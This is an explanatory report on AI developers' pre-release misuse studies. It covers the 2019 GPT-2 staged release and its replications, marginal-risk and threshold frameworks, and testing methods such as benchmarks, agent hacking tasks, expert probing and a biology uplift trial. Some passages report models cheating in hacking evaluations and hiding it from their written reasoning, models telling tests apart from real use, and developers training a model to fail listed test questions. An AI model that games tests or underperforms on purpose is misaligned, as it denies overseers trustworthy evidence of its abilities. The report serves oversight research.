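# Are AI developers' voluntary misuse studies adequate, and can smaller institutions match them?

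## Pre-release misuse studies and the GPT-2 case of 2019

In a pre-release misuse study, the developer of an AI model investigates how people could use the model to do harm, and how likely they are to do so, before releasing it. In most places developers decide for themselves how to run these studies and what to do with the results, which is a form of self-regulation. The first prominent case was GPT-2, a text-writing model that the San Francisco company OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until nine months later, after studying how people might abuse it.

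### Models, weights and forms of release

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word from all the words before it (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). People answer questions, summarise reports and translate sentences in those pages, so a program that predicts the pages well learns some of the same skills.

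Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, which Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* describes as the core of the model. Anyone who has the weights has the model. A model's size usually means its number of weights, which engineers usually give as a count of "parameters".

A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and alter it. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them or control how others fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a special purpose. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, which could write new reviews for a given star rating and type of product after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews.

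Under hosted access, a model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can filter and monitor the requests and cut users off. OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI could not stop misuse of GPT-2 this way because it had published that model's weights.

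Staged release means releasing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, and in 2026 Anthropic staged Claude Mythos Preview by user group, giving it only to selected organisations.

### The four releases of GPT-2

Machine learning researchers normally publish their paper, code and model together so that others can check and build on the work. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper, the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 and the code for producing text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Axios' *Keeping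 AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

GPT-2 was weak by present standards. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to delay the model's full release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The delay was meant only to limit how many organisations had such a model at first and to give the field some time to discuss what to do about it.

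| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The larger versions stay private for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could train its equal |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2; the partners' first results are in |
| November | 1.5 billion | Hardly more convincing to readers than the last version; no strong evidence of misuse |

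(OpenAI's early posts put the first three sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million. The models are the same.)

OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" until May, in a post that also listed what the company had considered before publishing the second version. It had looked at how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human help the writing needed, how soon others would replicate the model, what signs of use and abuse had appeared, how strong the demand for good uses was, and what experts advised. The list is sensible, but the post attaches no threshold to any item. In August, OpenAI still said only, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could plausibly change the plan for the last release, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance which finding would stop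 it.

### What the study measured

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and money, some motivated by ideology and others by curiosity. The middle tier held people who could program moderately well and might build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a goal over years.

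To learn about the two lower tiers, OpenAI monitored public online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual misuse.

The company also shared the unreleased versions with four research partners, under a legal agreement that it published for others to reuse. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. The other two, Cornell University and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied misuse more directly.

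At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the surveys, credibility was about 66% for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the larger ones. A person hand-picked the articles from the model's output to imitate a disinformation campaign whose staff choose the best drafts. This is a realistic test of that kind of campaign, but it means the surveys measured the model and its editor together. We can learn little from them about spam, where nobody reads each message before it goes out.

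OpenAI drew opposite lessons from this work within three months. In August the results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it reported scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355 million parameter model, 6.72 for the 774 million and 6.91 for the 1.5 billion, and the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish. Both inferences are defensible, but the second relies on a comparison with the 774 million model, which OpenAI had itself released in August. A developer that releases models in small enough increments can nearly always find little difference between one model and the next.

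The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got usable synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that the method worked, but left open whether extremist groups would use it or gain anything over writing propaganda by hand.

OpenAI built a detector, a second model that tries to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It recognised about 95% of the text from the largest version. For example, if 1% of a million posts were synthetic, and the detector also mistook 5% of human posts for synthetic ones, it would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. With an accuracy of 99.9% on both kinds, it would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.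 In November it accepted that 95% was too low for a detector to work without human judgement and data about where a message came from. It still published the detector, though malicious users could practise evading it.

### What the study could not show

The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" is weaker than it looks. State-backed groups have the most skill and money, and they do not plan their work on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats and could hardly observe these groups. It also said it could not devote significant resources to countering them, a job it thought better suited to governments and specialist firms. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, so the monitoring could not provide direct evidence about misuse of the largest one.

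Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, reviewed the forecasts five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the misuses on the February list had happened, but mostly with much better models, much later, and so far with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few such organisations exist, and misuse spread when the tools became simple enough for anyone to use. Clark thinks the most disruptive use has been the mass production of low-grade text to earn money online, which was not on the list. He also criticised the evidence behind the list, because OpenAI had tested synthetic news against real news but had run no experiments on impersonation.

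The misjudgement affected GPT-3. OpenAI had focused on political disinformation, and it capped the length of the hosted model's output because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap made little difference to violations of OpenAI's rules. The abuse OpenAI encountered included advertising for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI could change course because hosting the model let it monitor use. After an open-weight release, a wrong forecast is much harder to notice, and the developer can do little about it.

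### The replications

Two replication attempts became public during the nine months. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, set out to rebuild the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They gathered web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three up-votes, removed duplicates and text in other languages, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reports scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

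They published their weights in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. They reasoned that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for recognising synthetic text. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow work on countermeasures than to slow replication. People were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

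Connor Leahy, also a student, worked alone. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, again with free computing from Google, and announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July. He set out his reasons at length and asked readers to argue him out of it. Three OpenAI staff, Clark among them, talked with him for an hour and did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, did. The argument that worked had little to do with GPT-2. Someone would one day build a truly dangerous model, Leahy wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, and by then researchers needed a settled habit of respecting each other's safety concerns and of taking time over a release. He kept the weights private. (He later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that went on to publish open-weight models of its own.)

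Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be poor. Researchers score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. In his *Addendum* he judged it perhaps less capable of writing text than the smallest version OpenAI had published. He had let test data mix with training data and used measures he did not fully understand, and he learned how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help. He had therefore spent several days publicly debating whether to release a model whose danger he overestimated, and he could as easily have underestimated it.

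The replications imply that withholding GPT-2 was a weak way to keep the capability from malicious people, but worked somewhat better as a way to gain a few months. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), from the public vulnerability database AVID, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have had the model before OpenAI released it. A state would have had both. In August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups with a replica, and none had yet published a full-size model. But that restraint was voluntary, and it ended the same month.

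Clark now suspects that withholding GPT-2 made matters worse, because some researchers built replicas to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an open release would have led to fewer replicas. This is an informed guess about people's motives, but his point about cost is firmer. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and about $250 to $500 in 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reported that the smallest version could by then be trained in an hour and a half.

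### The charge of publicity-seeking

Machine-learning researchers often criticized the decision, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a retrospective from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. VentureBeat reported this charge and noted that OpenAI had given up its purely non-profit status in March 2019 and had since raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The suspicion persists in Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, which starts from GPT-2 and argues that telling investors how dangerous a model is also tells them how powerful it is.

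Press coverage caused part of the uproar. In an essay on the model, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled finding the headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* observed that coverage immediately focused on the withheld model and that few outlets reported the research itself.

Other critics were concerned less with OpenAI's motives than with the effect on science. Researchers could not verify OpenAI's results without the model, and those who could not afford to build a replica were worst off. The online magazine The Gradient published both a call for release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research can continue sustainably only if developers consider the impact of what they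 release. Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) but declined to say that OpenAI had decided wrongly. He agreed with OpenAI's defenders that a proper analysis of misuse requires people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields.

Clark replied in 2019 that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one because AI had none. That answers the complaint that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the fuss, since it is better to rehearse on a weak model. It does not settle the charge about motives, and probably no reply could. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but doubted that it called for so much fanfare. His institute had itself adopted a staged release for Grover.

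The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof treated the matter as a general "pretext problem", in which an organisation can overstate a risk to justify secrecy that happens to suit it. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) proposed that developers who withhold a model should still disclose its capabilities and their reasons for withholding it, so that others can judge whether those reasons are credible. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard, since it published its reasons, its partners' results and a detection rate that it called inadequate. Commercial motives can also favour openness. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted from court documents by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped this would discourage rivals from releasing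 similar models and make it harder for new ones to raise money. Outsiders therefore learn little about a developer's motives from whether it releases or withholds a model, and do better to look at the evidence it offers.

### Norms for publication, and who applies them

OpenAI ended its work on GPT-2 with three recommendations to the field. Developers should build frameworks for weighing the benefits of a release against its harms, because OpenAI had found this hard before publication. They should enable many organisations to help analyse risks, through agreements like those OpenAI had with its four partners. And they should set up ways to communicate with each other, since OpenAI had often not known whom to approach at another organisation, or how to talk candidly about systems that both sides kept secret. A few developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019, including the makers of Grover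 and the start-up AI21 Labs, which published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that versions of GPT-2 and Grover of that size were already public. But the field did not agree on firm norms that year.

None of the recommendations settles who should make the decision. Crootof's candidates were the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government and an international body. With GPT-2, the developer, OpenAI, chose the questions, picked the partners, watched the forums, interpreted the surveys and decided when the evidence was good enough to go on. No one outside the company could overrule it. The case leaves open whether a study is adequate when the developer both runs it and judges the result.

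OpenAI could at least call on a policy team, four universities and institutes, and months of staff time. Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy had none of these when they built, or thought they had built, the same model. They were in the position of a small institution, meaning a university group, non-profit or company without the staff and money for the studies that the largest developers run. What can anyone reasonably ask of such a developer before it releases a model?

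## Deciding what a study must show

Whether the developer is OpenAI or two students with borrowed computing power, a misuse study is more useful when its question specifies who might misuse the model, what harm they might cause, and what the model is being compared with. For example, could criminals with ordinary programming skills break into hospital networks more often with this model than with the tools they already have? Tests can answer that at least roughly, and the answer could be yes or no. A broader question, such as "Could people misuse this model?", doesn't help anyone decide whether to release it, because the answer is yes for every capable model.

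### Threat models

A threat model is an explicit account of who might use an AI model to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and by what steps. AI developers took threat modelling from computer security and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), describes two ways to start. Analysts can begin with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backwards to what a model would have to contribute. They can also begin with what the model does well and work forwards to how someone might abuse it. The Forum says good threat modelling usually does both.

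In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The actor might be a gang of three who program competently but have never found a flaw in other people's software. To attack a hospital, they have to find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits it, spread through the network unnoticed, and get paid. The developer then asks which of these steps stops such gangs today. If it is finding the flaw, the study should test whether the model can find flaws, not whether it can write a good ransom note. The answer depends on the actor. A state agency already employs people who find flaws, so the same model might save the agency time without giving it any new ability. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticise researchers who discuss "cybersecurity risk" for often lumping together threats that need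 separate analysis, such as finding flaws and writing malware.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the probability of each step, first without language models and then with them, using past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gang's chances at the four steps are 10%, 50%, 50% and 40%. Its overall chance is then 1%, or two successes in 200 attempts. If the model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 30%, the gang succeeds six times. If it only raises the chance of getting paid from 40% to 60%, the gang succeeds three times. These results are only as good as the estimates behind them, so it matters whether reviewers examine the estimates carefully. In a simple test of this, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning for each, before sending them to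 a cybersecurity expert for review.

Disinformation requires a different chain of steps. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes how language models could change the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. Cheaper text may attract more propagandists and make new tactics affordable, such as conversing with each target individually. Because a model words every message differently, investigators may no longer find the copied passages that often help them recognise a campaign. To succeed, a propagandist needs a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Someone can intervene at each of these points, but the developer mainly controls the first two. A survey of whether readers find the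 text credible, like the one Cornell ran on GPT-2, provides little evidence about distribution. Better text may hardly help a campaign whose main difficulty is keeping its fake accounts from being removed.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The four extra break-ins in the ransomware example are the model's marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and worked through two examples. They wrote the steps for open-weight models, but a developer can apply them to hosted models too.

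| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexualised images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for a way in | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long had free tools for this | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot on the Telegram app made over 100,000 images |
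| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, repair flaws and pay outsiders to report them | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on home computers |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models depict specific people and need little skill; there are documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Models also help defenders find flaws | Nobody can recall the models, but action against distribution is feasible |
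| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers | Old models stay in use whatever safeguards new ones have |
| Conclusion in February 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Nobody can withdraw the released weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how dangerous a release is. The two cases differ mostly in steps 2 and 4. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, whereas the image models let unskilled people do something that had been difficult.

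Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, and found six of them incomplete. All seven identified a threat, at least in part, but the four on tailored phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk. In biology, for example, a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on the internet. An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe. They think the gaps also explain why the debate had been so contentious, since researchers were relying on different steps and assumptions. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

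A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date. In their verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption, later readers know what to recheck.

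The size of the existing risk matters as much as the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits of release and cannot cover misuses nobody has thought of. In 2019, for example, nobody at OpenAI thought of low-grade text written for advertising money.

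### Absolute thresholds and what developers do in doubt

Under an absolute threshold, a model counts as dangerous once it reaches a named ability, regardless of what else is available. One such ability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, is significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. A fixed threshold gives outsiders something stable to check and lets the developer prepare safeguards before it needs them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a developer who holds to a fixed threshold may fall behind less careful rivals, and that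 real threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

In practice, a "significantly helping" threshold is closer to marginal risk than it sounds, because help has to be measured against a baseline. Developers often fix that baseline at a date. OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Both are marginal thresholds with a baseline that does not move. Meta went to the opposite extreme in its 2025 framework, under which a model is "critical" only if the harm would not occur without that particular model (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because the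 harm could occur with the other.

Tests often fail to show which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its rules called for stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that, while testing continued, the company added filters that block a narrow class of requests and answers about weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. It could remove these safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

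This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, which seems right when wrongly calling a model safe could lead to many deaths, while an unnecessary filter uses some computing power and wrongly blocks some requests. But it works best when the developer hosts the model. Users can fine-tune away the safeguards of an open-weight model, so a developer that cannot rule out that its model has reached a threshold has to host it, delay release or accept the risk. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test every model both with and without its safeguards. For open-weight models, the result without safeguards deserves more attention.

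Ruling out that a model has crossed a capability threshold is also getting harder. Anthropic (2026) reported this difficulty in February for its threshold on automated AI research, and admitted that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. Later that month it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

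### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases compound. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, and everyone considers 5% too little to hold up a release. After ten releases the risk is 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times its starting level, although no study reported an increase of more than 5%. After fifteen releases it has doubled. A developer that measured from the starting point would find increases of 5%, then 10.25%, then 15.8%, so a limit of 10% would stop the second release.

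The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that smaller steps make each release look safer, a problem familiar from GPT-2, and that several developers are taking steps at once. If ten companies each add 1% a month to the total risk, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such growth could go unnoticed, partly because developers have no shared baseline.

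Comparison with a rival's model makes this worse. Williams and colleagues found six companies whose policies explicitly or implicitly allowed such comparisons. OpenAI, for example, could relax a safeguard if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the release and the lack of protection rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A company seldom knows enough about a rival's safeguards to meet the first condition. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, since some widely available ones already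 lack adequate safeguards.

Those who defend measuring marginal risk can answer part of this. The calculation assumes that each release adds something new, but similar models overlap, and a fraudster who has one good model gains little from a second. Defences also improve. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better filters and repairs then cut it by 5%, ten rounds leave it about 2.5% lower than at the start. Absolute risk is also hard to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Restraint by one company may achieve little. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

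The 63% is therefore a warning about method, not a forecast. But the replies do not show that total risk stays acceptable, because comparing one release with the last does not measure total risk. A commenter on the blog post, defending the idea of overlap, imagined several developers racing to build a system that could kill everyone. Adding a third developer to two raised the chance of disaster by less than 3 percentage points, from 86.4% to 89.3%. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows that a marginal increase can look harmless even when the total risk is appalling. The overlap may also be smaller than its defenders assume. Williams and colleagues note that criminals may not know about the rival's model, may find it harder to use, or may do more harm with two models together than with either alone.

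A study should report two figures. A comparison with the tools available at a fixed date shows whether the model's abilities are dangerous, and a comparison with today's tools shows how much good it would do to withhold the model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers use baselines inconsistently and asks them at least to say which kind they use. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and a separate trust must both approve the risk report. A small institution can usually contribute most to the comparison with today's tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes only a simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, but the most intensive testing and an outside audit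 for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

### Five tests of an adequate study

A developer can choose a good question and still run a poor study. Outsiders can judge the study by five tests, each with a recognisable sign of failure.

1. The study asks the right question. It names the actor, the harm and the baseline, and examines the model in the form that people will receive. A developer fails this test if it studies a hosted version with the filters on and then publishes the weights.

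2. The study could have detected the danger. "We found no evidence" means something only if a dangerous model would have produced a different result. The usual sign of failure is weak elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for this. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a careful tester may miss something.

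3. Someone independent checks the study. It fails if every reviewer works for the developer or depends on it for income. Having outsiders run some of the tests is not enough if the developer alone decides what the results mean.

4. The result can change the release decision. Look for a finding, named in advance, that would delay the release or add safeguards. OpenAI named none for GPT-2. A launch date that the developer fixed before testing began is another bad sign.

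5. The developer reports the study well enough for others to judge it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities, covering what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. A report fails if it announces that the risk is low but leaves out the tasks, the comparison and the score that would have led to a different conclusion.

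## Measuring what a model would let a malicious user do

Developers have four main ways to test whether a model would help someone do harm. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they can ask the model exam questions, give it tasks to carry out on a computer, ask experts to probe it, or run a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. A developer can run a question set on every new version of a model, but a laboratory trial takes months, and newer models may have replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appear.

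### Question sets

A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions that a computer can mark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed how eight developers tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are especially useful because outsiders can read sample questions and compare scores across developers and over time.

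Models soon master these question sets. Once most models score close to full marks, a set is saturated and no longer separates a dangerous model from a harmless one. By June 2025 this had largely happened to two of the three most common biology sets. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and avoids questions with answers on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

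Ho and Berg, who wrote the review for the research group Epoch AI, argue that a low score on such sets is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. For example, one set inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to spot them. An attacker can download the correct protocol, so a model that spots the errors may give them little extra help. Written questions also can't show whether a person could keep cells alive or get access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg conclude that the developers' tests gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

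A low score is also not reassuring if the developer has trained the model for the test. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 specialists, advises keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game them. A developer could game a test of dangerous knowledge by training the model to fail the listed questions while keeping its related knowledge. A tester can check for this by writing new questions on the same subject.

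### Agent tasks and their budgets

An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line. To measure an agent's hacking ability, testers usually give it "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden string of characters. Success shows that the model can carry out an attack, not just describe one. These exercises suit hacking far better than biology, because attackers hack mostly at a computer, while biology requires someone to do the laboratory work.

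The tester has to decide when to give up on an attempt. The usual limit is a number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the testing company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both much more than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token limit, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

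Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a developer had set its threshold at 20%, a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model was far below it, although the model would cross it at about 14 million.

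These results come from hacking tasks, and AISI notes that METR's work suggests the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks. A developer can check its own tasks by plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Irregular also suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as failing attempts use up more of it. Its lowest point shows the budget at which an attacker would pay the least per success. An attempt at AISI's limit cost only about $10 on average, but a study needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

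Budgets are the clearest example of why cheap studies err towards judging a model safe. Developers save money by allowing fewer tokens, attempts and tools, and by spending less time looking for instructions that work. Nearly all of these limits lower the model's score, and none of them applies to a real attacker. A failure may therefore show only that the tester stopped too early, although a genuine success does prove that the model can do the task.

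Cheating is the main exception. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for it. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is. Asking the model about it is unreliable, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore reads its test records before it publishes a result. A low-budget study is likely to skip this step too, so it can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them. But a developer has more reason to look for mistakes in a result that delays a release than in one that permits it.

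### Probing by experts

Experts can also talk to a model as a malicious user might, follow up whatever looks promising and judge the answers. This finds problems that nobody thought to put in a question set. Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 for *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a study for the research institute RAND. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

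They dispute the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They think that developers who count on amateurs lacking tacit knowledge may have a false sense of security.

The dialogues are good evidence that the models could supply the information, but much weaker evidence about what an amateur would do with it, because experts know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Without a comparison group, probing cannot show how much the model adds beyond a search engine and a textbook. When experts find nothing, the result depends heavily on who they were, how long they had and whether the safeguards were off, details that Ho and Berg found developers often leave out.

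### Controlled trials with people

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or related task with a model than without it. A controlled trial measures it directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory so far, in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

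The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each person had 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks.

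Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

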